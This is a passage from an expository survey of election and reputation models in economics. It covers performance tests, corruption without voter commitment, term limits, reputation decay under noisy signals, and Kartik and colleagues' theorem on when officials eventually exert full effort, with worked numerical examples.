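The table follows an official who succeeds every time, using the same δ and κ.

| Successes so far, without a failure | Standing (u) | Chance of surviving a failure now | Effort in good circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 7% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 36% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 100% | 1 |
| 17 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 18 | 1 | cannot fail | 0 |

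A newcomer loses his job at his first failure. After eight successes he can survive one failure, but he loses much of the standing he has built up. After eighteen he has a job for life and stops making any effort. First-term officials are the most vulnerable because they have no past success to protect them. Nobody works harder than they do, though in this example officials keep up full effort until they are one success away from complete security. The prospect of that security makes a newcomer willing to work at full effort, whereas a simple test could obtain only 94 per cent of it.

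If μ = 0.8, fewer than 2 per cent of newcomers succeed eighteen times in a row. A few more reach complete security despite an occasional failure. Since there is always another newcomer, some official is certain to reach it eventually, and from then on voters receive nothing. The voters' best plan therefore ends in permanent shirking rather than full effort. Voters accept this because they discount the distant future, so the early effort is worth more to them than what they will lose later.

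It is hard to believe that an electorate would honour such a promise. In the model, voters honour it because breaking it would lead every later official to shirk and leave voters no better off. Acharya and colleagues therefore also consider voters who abandon any arrangement once its prospects become too poor. These voters limit how secure an official can become, so nobody gets a job for life. An official's standing still rises with success and falls with failure, and even an official at the limit does some work. When δ lies between 1/(2 − μ) and κ, such an arrangement can leave voters better off at all times than any simple test. The example meets this condition, since 1/(2 − 0.8) is about 0.83. Voters who cannot bind themselves may therefore still have reason to consider a long record.

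A well-paid job outside politics can serve as the reward instead. If officials receive attractive enough offers while in office, they leave before they become entrenched, and voters can start again with a newcomer to whom they owe nothing. Such offers also have a drawback for voters, because an official who expects to leave soon cares less about what voters might do for him later.

### Would voters carry out the threat?

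If a performance test keeps every official working, voters know that an official who fails it was merely unlucky. He is no worse than his replacement and would presumably keep working, so it is unclear why voters should remove him.

The traditional answer is that voters who are indifferent between the incumbent and a challenger, like Ferejohn's, may as well follow their rule. This answer fails if replacing an official has even a slight downside for voters. Those who expect the same work from both candidates will then keep the incumbent, and officials who foresee this will not fear the test.

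*On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk* (Dutta and Yanni, 2017) describes a related result by Philippe Aghion and Matthew Jackson, in which officials must judge when a risky policy is worth trying and a failure may expose them as incompetent. Aghion and Jackson assume that behaviour depends only on voters' current beliefs about the incumbent's competence. Under that assumption, if replacement costs little and voters cannot commit themselves, voters do no better than if they replaced the official every period. Dutta and Yanni show that a two-term limit can improve matters. A newcomer then has two terms left and an incumbent only one, so voters may value the newcomer more even when they consider both equally competent, which can give them a reason to bear the cost of replacing the incumbent.

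Kartik and colleagues create a difference between the incumbent and the newcomer without a term limit. In their full-effort equilibrium, everyone expects that an opportunist who has failed will shirk if voters keep him. With π0 = 0.2 and c = 0.05, replacing an incumbent who has failed gives the voter 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, because a newcomer will certainly work. Keeping him gives her an expected 0.2, because he will work only if he is a good type. She therefore strictly prefers to remove him, even though she knows that he worked last period and that his reputation is as good as a newcomer's.

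The expectation is self-fulfilling. An opportunist who has failed shirks because he believes the next voter will remove him whatever he does, and she will want to remove him because she believes he will shirk. An official with a clean record works because he expects to stay if he passes. Voters do not need to coordinate across elections or sacrifice anything now for future benefit, and the same construction works with a single patient voter.

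This is a better answer than indifference, but it has two weak points. The first concerns voters' beliefs about an official they kept by mistake. Suppose he then produced two Passes in a row. Only a good type was supposed to be working, so by Bayes' rule his reputation would rise from 0.2 to just over 0.95. Voters would now prefer him to a newcomer, and an opportunist who foresaw this might go back to work after the mistake. Kartik and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that voters would hold a low opinion of him from then on, whatever his results. Their definition of equilibrium allows this because it doesn't restrict beliefs after a voter keeps someone she was certain to remove. They note that when replacement is free, a slightly modified construction satisfies a stricter definition.

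The other weak point is practical. Voters who follow the rule never see how a failed official behaves when he keeps his job, so they can't learn from experience whether their expectation is right. If they believed he would go back to work as before, they would not remove him, and the test would no longer work. The costs and signals don't determine which of these beliefs voters will hold.

### Corruption without commitment

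*Corrupt Voting* (Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It assumes that some politicians are honest and the rest take bribes when it suits them. Voters learn at the start of each period whether the incumbent is corrupt. The incumbent then gets the chance to take a bribe of random size. If he takes it, the public finds out with a fixed probability, and voters decide whether to keep him. An honest incumbent may turn corrupt later, and replacing an official has a cost.

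In the equilibrium that Levine and colleagues single out, corrupt officials take every bribe. Voters already know the incumbent is corrupt, so they learn nothing more about him from an exposed bribe. The money is gone, and he will behave the same way next period whether or not he was caught. Voters therefore treat exposed and unexposed officials alike, removing every corrupt official if replacement is easy and keeping them all if it is hard. Either way, an official gains nothing by refusing a bribe.

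In one of Levine and colleagues' numerical examples, half of all newcomers are honest, an honest official stays honest with probability 3/4, the discount factor is 0.8, the public learns of half the bribes taken, and bribes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Voters lose the amount of the bribe. They remove all corrupt officials if replacement costs less than 0.5 and none if it costs more. By Levine and colleagues' formula for the long run, officials take bribes in a third of all periods in the first case and in every period in the second. Their statement that elections offer "no defense against corruption" is thus too strong for the first case, because voters can still remove corrupt officials even though they cannot deter them.

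If voters could commit themselves, then at intermediate costs (between about 0.29 and 0.74 in this example) they would remove corrupt officials caught taking a bribe and keep the others. A corrupt official would then refuse any bribe below about 0.38 in the hope of still being in office when a larger one came along. A constitution that bars convicted politicians from office might commit voters to removing those who are caught, and Levine and colleagues suggest that public anger could do the same. It is harder to commit them to keeping an official whom everyone knows to be corrupt because nobody has caught him.

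One of the three assumptions behind the contrast with Kartik and colleagues is that Levine and colleagues consider only strict equilibria, in which voters are never indifferent. They object that indifferent voters would be "acting for no good reason" and that equilibria with such voters hold only for special parameter values. The first objection has some merit, but the second is less convincing because, in their own example, equilibria with some discipline exist at every replacement cost between about 0.43 and 0.5.

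They also assume Markov strategies, under which an official's behaviour may depend on whether voters know he is corrupt but not on his past record. This rules out the expectation that supports the full-effort equilibrium, because a corrupt official must behave the same before and after a bribe is exposed. Without that restriction, discipline can return even though voters know his type and are not indifferent.

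Suppose replacement costs 0.55 in the example. Voters expect a corrupt official with a clean record to refuse bribes below 0.38, and one with an exposed bribe on his record to take everything. From the election onwards, the discounted sum of their expected losses from bribes and replacements is:

- 1.92 if they replace the incumbent;
- 1.93 if they keep a corrupt incumbent with an exposed bribe for one more period and then replace him;
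- 1.82 if they keep a corrupt incumbent with a clean record.

They slightly prefer to remove the exposed official and clearly prefer to keep the other. An official who expects this treatment will behave as they predict. Officials then take bribes in about 38 per cent of periods instead of in every period. The arrangement works only for replacement costs between about 0.43 and 0.60, but it requires no commitment.

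The remaining assumption is that voters discover the incumbent's type before they vote. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that things are different in models without this assumption, such as Banks and Sundaram's from 1998. If voters are unsure whether an official is honest, catching him taking a bribe shows them that he is not. They then have a reason to remove him that does not depend on how they expect failed officials to behave, and his fear of being caught may keep him from taking bribes.

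## Reputation for being a good type, and why it wears out

In the full-effort equilibrium, voters remove an unlucky official only because they expect him to shirk if he stays. They would have a stronger reason if a bad result were evidence about the official himself, as it is in the selection view of elections, which Kartik and colleagues credit Fearon with popularising. On this view, voters keep an incumbent if they expect him to serve them better than a newcomer would, and otherwise replace him. They do not vote to reward or punish. Selection still disciplines officials as a by-product, because those who want to stay work in order to look like the kind of person voters keep.

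Even a very small share of good types gives voters such a reason. Suppose that one newcomer in a hundred is a good type, that p = 0.9 and that opportunists always shirk. A Pass raises an incumbent's reputation from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and a Fail lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. If replacement is free, even these small differences decide the vote. Ferejohn's indifferent voters could adopt whichever standard best motivated officials, but voters who care about type cannot. Officials know that these voters will keep an incumbent who missed a useful standard if he still looks better than a newcomer.

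The argument holds only if c is below π0, as in the basic model. With c = 0.05 in this example, the voter would keep even an incumbent who had failed.

### Officials who can be re-elected once

Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Agency Problems*, worked out how selection affects effort when voters cannot commit themselves in advance. In their model, a long-lived principal employs a series of agents, each for at most two periods. Each agent knows his own ability, and more able agents find effort easier. Results depend on effort and luck. Squintani presents the model for students in *Models of Elections*.

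Nobody can threaten an agent with dismissal in his second period, so he does only what he would do unprompted. More able agents do more, which is why the principal wants them. They also work harder in the first period, because they have more to gain from a second and find effort easier. A good result in the first period is therefore evidence of ability, and a forward-looking principal keeps an agent whose result exceeds a cutoff.

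Every type of official works less in his second period than in his first. Yet Banks and Sundaram found that retained officials outperform untried ones on average, because those who survive are more able.

This arrangement fails if officials do not differ in ability. If they worked harder in their first period than in their second, the principal would prefer a newcomer to any incumbent and would dismiss every incumbent. Newcomers would then gain nothing from the extra work.

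Each type therefore works harder in a mixed pool than in a pool of only his own type. Banks and Sundaram nevertheless concluded that uncertainty about types cannot benefit the principal "except in uninteresting cases". This is because she keeps an agent only if she expects at least as much from him as from a newcomer, and no retained agent does more than the best type would do without the threat of dismissal. She therefore cannot expect more than that from newcomers either, so she would do at least as well with a pool of only the best type and no threat of dismissal.

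Whether this is discouraging depends on what the pool is compared with. According to Squintani, adding worse types to a pool cannot help the principal, and adding better ones cannot hurt her. But a mixed pool can serve her better than a uniform one whose members, left to themselves, would produce the same average results. Voters cannot fill the pool with the best type, so the comparison with a uniform pool of the same average seems more relevant to them.

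Banks and Sundaram had earlier studied selection without a two-term limit in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Repeated Elections Model* (1993). Kartik and colleagues count theirs among the few such models, and report that none of the models they list shows that selection leads voters to the best outcome in the long run.

### A two-term limit in numbers

The following illustrative calculation adds a two-term limit to Kartik and colleagues' model. Let p = 0.9, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.8, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0, and assume that voters are short-lived.

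An opportunist in his second term has nothing left to gain and shirks, so the effort voters expect from a second-term official equals his reputation. If all newcomers worked, an incumbent's reputation would stay at 0.2, while voters would expect an effort of 1 from a newcomer. Nobody would get a second term, so opportunists would have no reason to work. If no opportunist newcomer worked, an incumbent with a Pass would be re-elected, as in the basic model, and opportunists would then want to work.

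The equilibrium lies in between. Opportunist newcomers must work with a probability σ that leaves voters indifferent, after a Pass, between the incumbent and a newcomer:

0.18/(0.26 + 0.64σ) = 0.2 + 0.8σ.

The solution is σ ≈ 0.27, which makes both sides about 0.42. Opportunists are willing to work some of the time and shirk the rest only if the gain from working equals its cost. A Pass must therefore lead to re-election with probability r, where 0.8 × 0.8 × r = 0.3, so r is about 0.47. A Fail always leads to dismissal. About 42 per cent of good types win a second term, compared with 15 per cent of opportunists. Expected effort is 0.42 in every period, whether the official is in a first or second term.

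Without a term limit, the same parameters allow full effort, because full effort requires only that δ be at least 0.36. The limit reduces effort so much because voters will not reward a newcomer with another term if they expect less from him in that term than from his replacement.

Changing the share of good types shows how much discipline selection produces.

| Share of good types in the pool | Chance that an opportunist newcomer works | Expected effort in every period |
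|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.69 |

With one good type in a hundred, expected effort is about six times what the good types alone would supply, but still very low. In every row with good types, voters get more effort than the good types alone would supply, but less than the full effort they would get if there were no opportunists. This is consistent with Banks and Sundaram's results.

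The effort cost κ does not appear in the equation for σ, so opportunists would work no more often if κ fell to 0.1. Voters would just re-elect them less often after a Pass, with probability 0.16 instead of 0.47. Making office more attractive therefore does not make opportunists work more here. The illustration also brings back some of the indifference that good types were supposed to remove, because with only two signals voters are indifferent after every Pass. With a continuous range of results, as in Banks and Sundaram's model, they can be indifferent only at the cutoff.

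In *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, Kartik and Van Weelden (2018) avoid the ceiling on effort by assuming that votes also depend on chance events. A better reputation then always improves an official's prospects, even if voters expect newcomers to work harder than he will. Suppose his chance of re-election is 50 per cent when voters expect equal effort from him and a newcomer, and changes by half a percentage point for each percentage point of difference between the two. In the example, opportunist newcomers then never work if κ = 0.3, work about 39 per cent of the time if κ = 0.1, and work more than 97 per cent of the time if κ = 0.01. In the last case only about 11 per cent of newcomers win a second term, because voters know that an opportunist will stop working once he has it. Kartik and Van Weelden predict this incumbency disadvantage where the wish for re-election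 improves behaviour. Where it leads officials to pander instead, voters may prefer an official who no longer has to seek re-election, which gives incumbents an advantage.

Models with only two periods leave out the problem that newcomers set a demanding standard for incumbents. With the illustration's numbers but only two periods and one election, an official elected in the second period never faces voters again and offers expected effort of only 0.2, so an incumbent needs only a reputation above 0.2 to win. If opportunists shirked at all in the first period, a Pass would be enough to win re-election, and each would prefer to work. So they all work in the first period, and the election no longer separates them from good types.

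Duggan and Martinelli find a similar shift in a two-period model with a continuous range of policies. Some below-average politicians randomise between "taking it easy" (staying close to what they would do anyway) and "going for broke" (imitating better types). As office becomes more valuable, voters' cutoff for re-election rises without limit. Under their stronger assumptions, every type goes for broke with probability approaching one, and almost all win re-election. Voters gain if more of the policy is always better. If the policy can go too far, as economic stimulus can, officials overshoot to prove themselves.

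### What a reputation is worth to a patient player

A two-term official can use his reputation in only one election. An official who stayed forever could build a reputation over many periods and benefit from it for the rest of his career. Economists have studied this case mainly by looking at firms and customers. In these studies, a long-lived firm that nobody can replace faces a new customer each period, and a customer who distrusts the firm can only buy something else.

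The standard example, which Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, use throughout their survey, has these payoffs:

| | Customer buys the customised product | Customer buys the standard product |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works | firm 2, customer 3 | firm 0, customer 2 |
| Firm shirks | firm 3, customer 0 | firm 1, customer 1 |

The firm earns 1 more by shirking than by working, whatever the customer does. A customer wants the customised product only if she thinks the firm is more likely to work than to shirk. If they met only once, the firm would shirk, she would buy the standard product, and each would get 1. If the firm could bind itself to work, it would get 2. A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most he could earn by publicly committing himself in advance. Here the firm's is 2 if it can commit only to a single definite action.

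Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed that a small chance of being a good type can be almost as valuable to a firm as a binding commitment. The argument is simplest when customers can see past effort. Suppose they think there is a one in a thousand chance that the firm is a type that always works. An ordinary firm can imitate that type. A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the firm is at most 50% likely to work, so if it works anyway, its reputation at least doubles. After this happens nine times, its reputation exceeds one half, and every later customer buys the customised product as long as the firm keeps working.

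A firm that imitates the good type therefore has at most nine bad periods. Even if these all come at the start and it earns nothing in them, its average payoff is at least 2δ⁹, which is about 1.83 if δ = 0.99. Any equilibrium must give the firm at least this much, since it could always choose to imitate. The guarantee is useless for an impatient firm, because at δ = 0.9 it is only 0.77, less than the firm could get by shirking in every period.

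Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to noisy signals in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). If signals statistically distinguish the firm's strategies, its lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs both approach its Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1, except in games with exceptional payoffs. Mailath and Samuelson give a short proof of the lower bound using relative entropy, a measure of how badly a forecast fits the true probabilities. If the firm always works and its initial reputation is μ, customers' total expected forecasting error over all periods, measured this way, cannot exceed −ln μ.

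For μ = 0.001 this limit is about 6.9. If p = 0.9, a customer who thinks the firm is at most 50% likely to work makes an error of at least 0.37, so the expected number of such customers is at most about 19. If p is only two thirds, the error is at least 0.057 and the bound rises to about 122. Noise makes a reputation slower to build, but the bound on the number of bad periods still does not depend on δ, so these periods matter little to a patient enough firm.

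The theorem guarantees a good payoff to the firm but not to its customers. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, notes that the standard model also has equilibria in which the firm seldom works and customers get only what they could secure on their own. In political terms, the official would benefit from his reputation while voters got little.

### How noisy results destroy a reputation

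Fudenberg and Levine's bounds describe a firm's prospects at the start of its life. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) examined its later reputation, assuming that signals are noisy and that an ordinary firm would not choose the good type's behaviour when customers respond to that behaviour. They proved that customers almost surely learn in the end that an ordinary firm is ordinary, so it loses its reputation however patient it is.

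First, beliefs must settle. By Bayes' rule, a customer's expectation of tomorrow's reputation equals today's reputation, because if she expected it to change, she would already have revised it. Since reputation also stays between 0 and 1, it cannot fluctuate by large amounts forever, so it converges.

It can stop moving in only a few ways. With π and σ as in the basic model, and the ordinary firm in the opportunist's place, a Pass raises the reputation by

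π(1 − π)(1 − σ)(2p − 1) / (chance of a Pass).

This approaches zero only if π approaches 0 or 1, so that the type becomes known, or σ approaches 1, so that the ordinary type comes to behave like the good one. Customers cannot become certain that an ordinary firm is good, because the odds that it is good do not rise on average. If π starts at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, the chance that an ordinary firm's reputation ever reaches 0.99 is at most about 0.25 per cent.

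That leaves the possibility that the reputation settles above zero while the ordinary type works like the good type. Customers would then trust the firm, and further results would hardly affect their opinion. From its record of results, the firm could work out that customers would keep trusting it for a long time whatever happened next. A single lapse would do it almost no harm, so it would shirk. But customers were supposed to be correct in expecting it to work. This contradiction rules out every outcome except the loss of the reputation.

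The wearing out of reputation depends on noise in the results. If customers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm and could bring a lasting loss of trust, and fear of this could preserve its reputation indefinitely. When results are noisy, customers blame a bad one on luck, so the firm is tempted to lapse repeatedly because each small lapse goes unpunished.

The theorem does not give a date by which a reputation wears out. If an ordinary firm shirks with a constant probability and p = 0.9, the approximate time for its reputation to fall from 0.2 to 0.01 is as follows.

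| Chance of shirking each period | Periods needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 110 |
| 1% | 9,200 |

If a firm shirks only rarely, its customers could take longer than any human career to find out. Eventual exposure, though certain, may therefore matter little to an official who serves ten or twenty periods.

This slow decline also explains how the theorem fits with Fudenberg and Levine's. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial reputation and consider firms patient enough to profit from it, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the firm's patience and follow the firm through time. As its reputation falls, the firm needs more patience for rebuilding to be worthwhile, and eventually it needs more than it has.

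Losing a reputation need not end all effort. Cripps and colleagues show that behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the game in which customers know the firm is ordinary. The possible equilibria depend on the signals. If p is two thirds in the customised-product example, the firm shirks in every period of the only equilibrium and gets 1 each time. If p = 0.9, a patient firm known to be ordinary can still average anything from 1 to 1.875, because customers can make their trust depend on recent results. This is a performance test of the kind Ferejohn proposed, and effort can outlast reputation only if customers adopt one.

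Holmström's managers stop working for a related reason, since the market learns their fixed ability. Holmström concluded from his model, and Cripps and colleagues from their theorem, that a lasting reputation needs a source of new uncertainty about types. Later work offers several ways to supply that uncertainty or to do without it.

### Types that change

Customers can never be sure of a firm's type if it can change without their noticing. *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (Mailath and Samuelson, 1998) makes this central to its model. Competent firms can choose to work, inept ones never do, and there is always a chance that an inept firm has replaced a competent one. In the later version, *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001), firms occasionally leave the market, potential entrants compete to inherit their reputations, and competent firms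 work to show that they are not inept.

A small chance of change keeps results informative. Suppose competent firms are working and p = 0.9. If customers are 99.99 per cent sure that a firm is competent, a Fail reduces this only to 99.91 per cent, so the firm can relax without losing much of its reputation. But if there is a 5 per cent chance each period that an inept owner has taken over unnoticed, customers can never start a period more than 95 per cent sure. A Fail then reduces their confidence to about 68 per cent.

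Mailath and Samuelson contrast a firm that separates itself from a bad type with Fudenberg and Levine's firm, which imitates a good one. But according to the lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation in Markets*, this distinction no longer holds when there are more than two types. Holmström's manager, for instance, tries to look both different from less able managers and similar to more able ones.

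Unlike an unseen change of ownership, an election replaces officials in full view. A newcomer does not inherit his predecessor's record, and his arrival casts no doubt on anyone still in office. An incumbent's reputation would stay uncertain only if he himself could change, perhaps through illness, new temptations or a job that comes to demand different skills. Christopher Phelan's 2006 model allows type to change over time, and Levine and colleagues likewise let honest officials turn corrupt. Parties and ministries are closer to the case of unseen ownership changes, because people come and go while the name stays the same. But the lasting reputation then belongs to the organisation, and its individual members may care much less about protecting it.

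### Short memories

Customers who forget the past cannot permanently learn a seller's type, and Pei shows that this can help them. In his model, each customer sees only how often the seller worked in the last K periods, not the order in which he did so or how long he has been in business. Some sellers always work. The rest are patient and find effort less burdensome when customers trust them.

Such a seller never gives up a good reputation planning to restore it later. If working were worthwhile for him while customers distrusted him, it would be even more worthwhile while they trusted him. He therefore has a clean recent record and is about to shirk in at most one period of his life. Customers can safely trust a clean record, and a seller who always works earns nearly as much as if he could commit to working, even if customers remember only one period.

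Whether customers also do well depends on the length of their memory, K. Suppose a seller shirks once every K periods, and customers trust him only if they think he is at least 80 per cent likely to work. If K is ten, a customer who sees one lapse in the last ten periods knows that he is not the committed type. But she puts the chance of another lapse now at only about one in ten, so she trusts him, and he can go on shirking every tenth period. If K is three, she puts the chance at about one in three and refuses. A longer memory lets more customers see each lapse but gives each of them less reason to act on it. Pei proves that customers come close to their first best in every equilibrium if and only if K is below some cutoff.

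Some voters do forget, but elections differ from this market in other ways. Pei's customers see effort with little or no noise, while voters see results that can depend heavily on luck. Voters also usually know how long an incumbent has served. A seller who has lost his customers' trust stays in business and can earn it back, but a dismissed official in the basic model cannot. Poor memory would also make it harder for voters to recognise a good type, who benefits them by staying for a long time.

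### Competition between established rivals

In *Reputation and Competition*, Hörner shows how rivals can keep a firm working even when customers are almost certain of its type. As in Mailath and Samuelson's model, some firms are inept and the others choose whether to work. A lone firm would slack off once customers were convinced it was competent, much as Holmström's managers do. With many firms, customers can compare each with others that have equally long records.

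Suppose a fifth of firms are competent and p = 0.9. A firm with five successes followed by a failure is still 99.94 per cent certain to be competent, while a rival with six successes is 99.999 per cent certain. The difference is tiny, but switching is free, and in the equilibria that Hörner studies all the customers leave after one bad result. Prices rise as a firm's record improves. A firm cannot win customers by cutting its price, because they would infer that it no longer had enough at stake to work. The threat of losing every customer keeps firms working, but it also drives competent firms out of the market whenever they are unlucky.

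In the reputational equilibria that Deb and Fanning study in *Reputation and competitive selection*, competent firms must work from the first period if the cost of effort is low enough and there are many initial entrants.

Elections usually don't involve this kind of competition. Voters who dismiss an official after five Passes and a Fail normally get an untested newcomer with a reputation of 0.2, not someone with six Passes in the same job. If reputation were all that mattered, they would keep the incumbent, and replacement costs would make them more reluctant to switch. Hörner's mechanism is more plausible where several mayors or governors with long records seek the same higher office, or where two well-known leaders alternate. Kartik and colleagues mention unfinished work by Nageeb Ali in which voters may rotate between two politicians. Under some conditions, the politicians eventually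 exert full effort in all the equilibria he considers, and not because voters have found a good type.

In the basic reputation model, a customer can withhold her trust from a firm but cannot replace it, so she faces the same firm each period until its type is known. Voters can replace an official long before then, so they may never learn his type.

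## When incentives can be strong: sustained effort is possible but not assured

Kartik and colleagues study the long-run effects of the power to replace officials. Their paper first appeared in December 2025, and the US National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in April 2026. Pei's curriculum vitae (2026) lists it as invited for revision at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

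### The main theorem

The answer depends on the full-effort condition, which determines whether the threat of removal could keep an opportunist always working. The theorem covers replacement costs below both π0 and 1 − π0. It says that the following claims are equivalent, so either all of them are true or none is:

- Every equilibrium reaches eventual full effort.
- No equilibrium has full effort.
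- The full-effort condition fails.

The possibilities are therefore:

| | Full effort | Eventual full effort |
|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | in some equilibria but not all | in some equilibria but not all |
| Condition fails | in no equilibrium | in every equilibrium |

No parameters guarantee full effort from the start, however patient officials are and however good the signals are, but eventual full effort is possible under all parameters.

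Kartik and colleagues first prove that an equilibrium always exists, because claims about every equilibrium would be vacuous for any parameters that allowed none. The proof is difficult because the value of replacing an official depends on how hard newcomers work, which is itself determined in equilibrium. They therefore analyse a game with only one politician. If the voter dismisses him, the game ends and the voter receives a payoff based on the politician's first-period effort, as if a successor would start out exactly as he did.

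When the condition holds, the full-effort equilibrium is the performance test in which voters remove every official at his first Fail. Under the theorem, the same conditions always permit another equilibrium, in which shirking never stops for good.

### Why newcomers work some of the time

The simplest bad equilibrium, in which voters dismiss every incumbent and no opportunist works, can't last if some politicians are good types. A firm's customers can refuse to trust it by buying the standard product, but a voter who dismisses one official gets another, who also has to choose whether to work. A Pass would make an incumbent look better than a newcomer, so the next voter would keep him. Without good types, universal shirking could last forever.

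A high replacement cost can also make shirking permanent. Kartik and colleagues point to Roger Myerson's 2006 model of a unitary democracy, a country with a single central government. For some parameters, the model has equilibria in which opportunists always shirk and voters never remove anyone. Suppose π0 = 0.2 and the replacement cost c is 0.25. If opportunists never work, a newcomer is worth 0.2 to the voter, so she would lose 0.05 even by replacing an official who was certain to shirk. The basic model excludes this case by keeping c below π0. Its bad equilibrium doesn't depend on a replacement cost and exists even when replacement is free.

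In that equilibrium, opportunist newcomers have to work some of the time. If effort is easy, voters lose little by replacing an official, and signals are precise, newcomers cannot always shirk, because a Pass would then make them look better than a newcomer and secure their jobs, which would give them a reason to work. They also cannot always work, at least when voters lose nothing by replacing an official. Voters would expect an effort of 1 from any newcomer, so they would keep an incumbent only if he was certain to work too. Everyone in office would then be working, which would make it a full-effort equilibrium.

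### An equilibrium in which shirking never ends

Let p = 0.9, κ = 0.3, δ = 0.8, π0 = 0.2 and c = 0. The full-effort condition requires δ to be at least 0.36, so it holds easily. Suppose opportunist newcomers work half the time. Voters then expect an effort of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 from a newcomer.

Until his first Pass, an official is in effect on probation. During this time, an opportunist works with some probability, and voters remove him with a fixed probability after each Fail. After the first Pass, he works in every period, and voters keep him until his next Fail, when they remove him. Everyone expects that an opportunist would shirk if voters kept him after that Fail.

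| Record | Reputation | Chance that voters remove him | Chance that an opportunist works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.20 | no vote yet | 0.50 |
| One Fail | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Two Fails | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.595 |
| Pass in the first period, no Fail since | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass in the first period, then a Fail | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |

To see that this is an equilibrium, we can check each stage, starting with an official who has already passed. He faces the ordinary performance test, so office is worth

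v = (0.2 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.5

to an opportunist, as an average per period. If he shirked once, he would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.24, so he works. The voter expects an effort of 1 from him and only 0.6 from a newcomer, so she keeps him.

After a Pass and a later Fail, an opportunist expects voters to remove him at the next election whatever he does, so he would shirk if he stayed for another period. The voter can count on effort only if the official is a good type, which has a probability of 0.31. She would get 0.6 from a newcomer, so she removes him.

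During probation, an opportunist mixes working and shirking, so he must be indifferent between them. In the same per-period units, effort lowers his payoff by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. It raises his chance of a Pass by 0.8, and the benefit arrives one period later, so it is discounted by another factor of 0.8. A Pass must therefore be worth 0.06/0.64, or about 0.094, more to him than a Fail. Since a Pass gives him a position worth 0.5, a Fail must leave him with one worth about 0.406.

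These figures determine how strict voters have to be. Office during probation is worth

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.406) ≈ 0.53.

An official who fails and survives the vote is back in that position. Voters must therefore keep him with probability 0.406/0.5325, or about 0.76. His prospects are the same after every early Fail, so this probability doesn't change.

Office is worth slightly more to an opportunist before his first Pass than after it, because that Pass ends his second chances. He still prefers a Pass to a Fail, since he might lose the job immediately after a Fail.

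For voters to remove some officials on probation and keep others, they must expect the same effort from such an official as from a newcomer. One Fail lowers his reputation to

(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.02/0.42 ≈ 0.048.

After one Fail, an official is less likely to be a good type, so an opportunist has to work more often to keep expected effort at 0.6. If he works 58 per cent of the time, expected effort is 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.58 = 0.6. Further Fails push the share of time he works towards 60 per cent. Opportunists with worse records therefore behave better. Kartik and colleagues compare this to theories in which partners start with little cooperation and increase it as the relationship continues, although the reasons differ. If replacement cost 0.05, voters would accept an expected effort of 0.55, and an opportunist with one Fail would work 53 per cent of the time.

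Every official in this equilibrium eventually leaves. One on probation either leaves or gets his first Pass, and after that he stays only until bad luck produces a Fail. Each is replaced by a newcomer who has a 40 per cent chance of shirking in his first period. Shirking therefore recurs for ever, and average effort stays below the first best, though only slightly in this example, at about 94 per cent.

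Opportunists don't work more when effort is less of a burden. Lowering κ from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves everyone's effort unchanged, but voters remove officials after an early Fail 12 per cent of the time instead of 24. With κ = 0.5, they do so 46 per cent of the time. If the full-effort condition only just holds, an early Fail always leads to removal.

The parameters also don't determine how often newcomers work. In this example, the same construction succeeds for any initial probability of working from about 0.27 up to, but not including, 1. Below 0.27, newcomers would be so unattractive that voters would rather keep an official who had passed and then failed. The construction also works with more than two results if voters use a cutoff and treat every result above it as a Pass.

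The construction depends on the full-effort condition. Without it, the threat of removal could not keep an opportunist working in every period after his first Pass. So the threat that makes full effort possible also supports the bad equilibrium.

### Removing officials who look better than a newcomer

In the example, 58 per cent of newcomers pass in their first period, and their reputation rises to

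(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.58 ≈ 0.31.

The official's reputation then stops changing. Opportunists now work as reliably as good types, so voters cannot learn from further results which type they have. An official with twenty Passes has the same reputation as one with a single Pass, and either loses his job at his next Fail. Voters remove him even though they know he has a 31 per cent chance of being a good type, compared with 20 per cent for his replacement.

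She is still right to remove him. She cares about effort, and about an official's type only as a guide to it. Opportunist newcomers work half the time, while an opportunist who has passed and then failed doesn't work at all. For the same reason, she keeps some officials with very poor reputations. An official who fails in his first period, survives the vote and then passes has a reputation of only 0.07, but his job is safe until his next Fail because everyone now expects him to work.

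Kartik and colleagues prove that any equilibrium without eventual full effort must include removals of this kind. In such an equilibrium, every official must eventually leave. If each newcomer had some chance of staying forever, one eventually would. That official would have to be a good type, because an opportunist who no longer feared removal would shirk, and voters would in time discover his type. With a good type permanently in office, effort would never stop, so the equilibrium would have eventual full effort.

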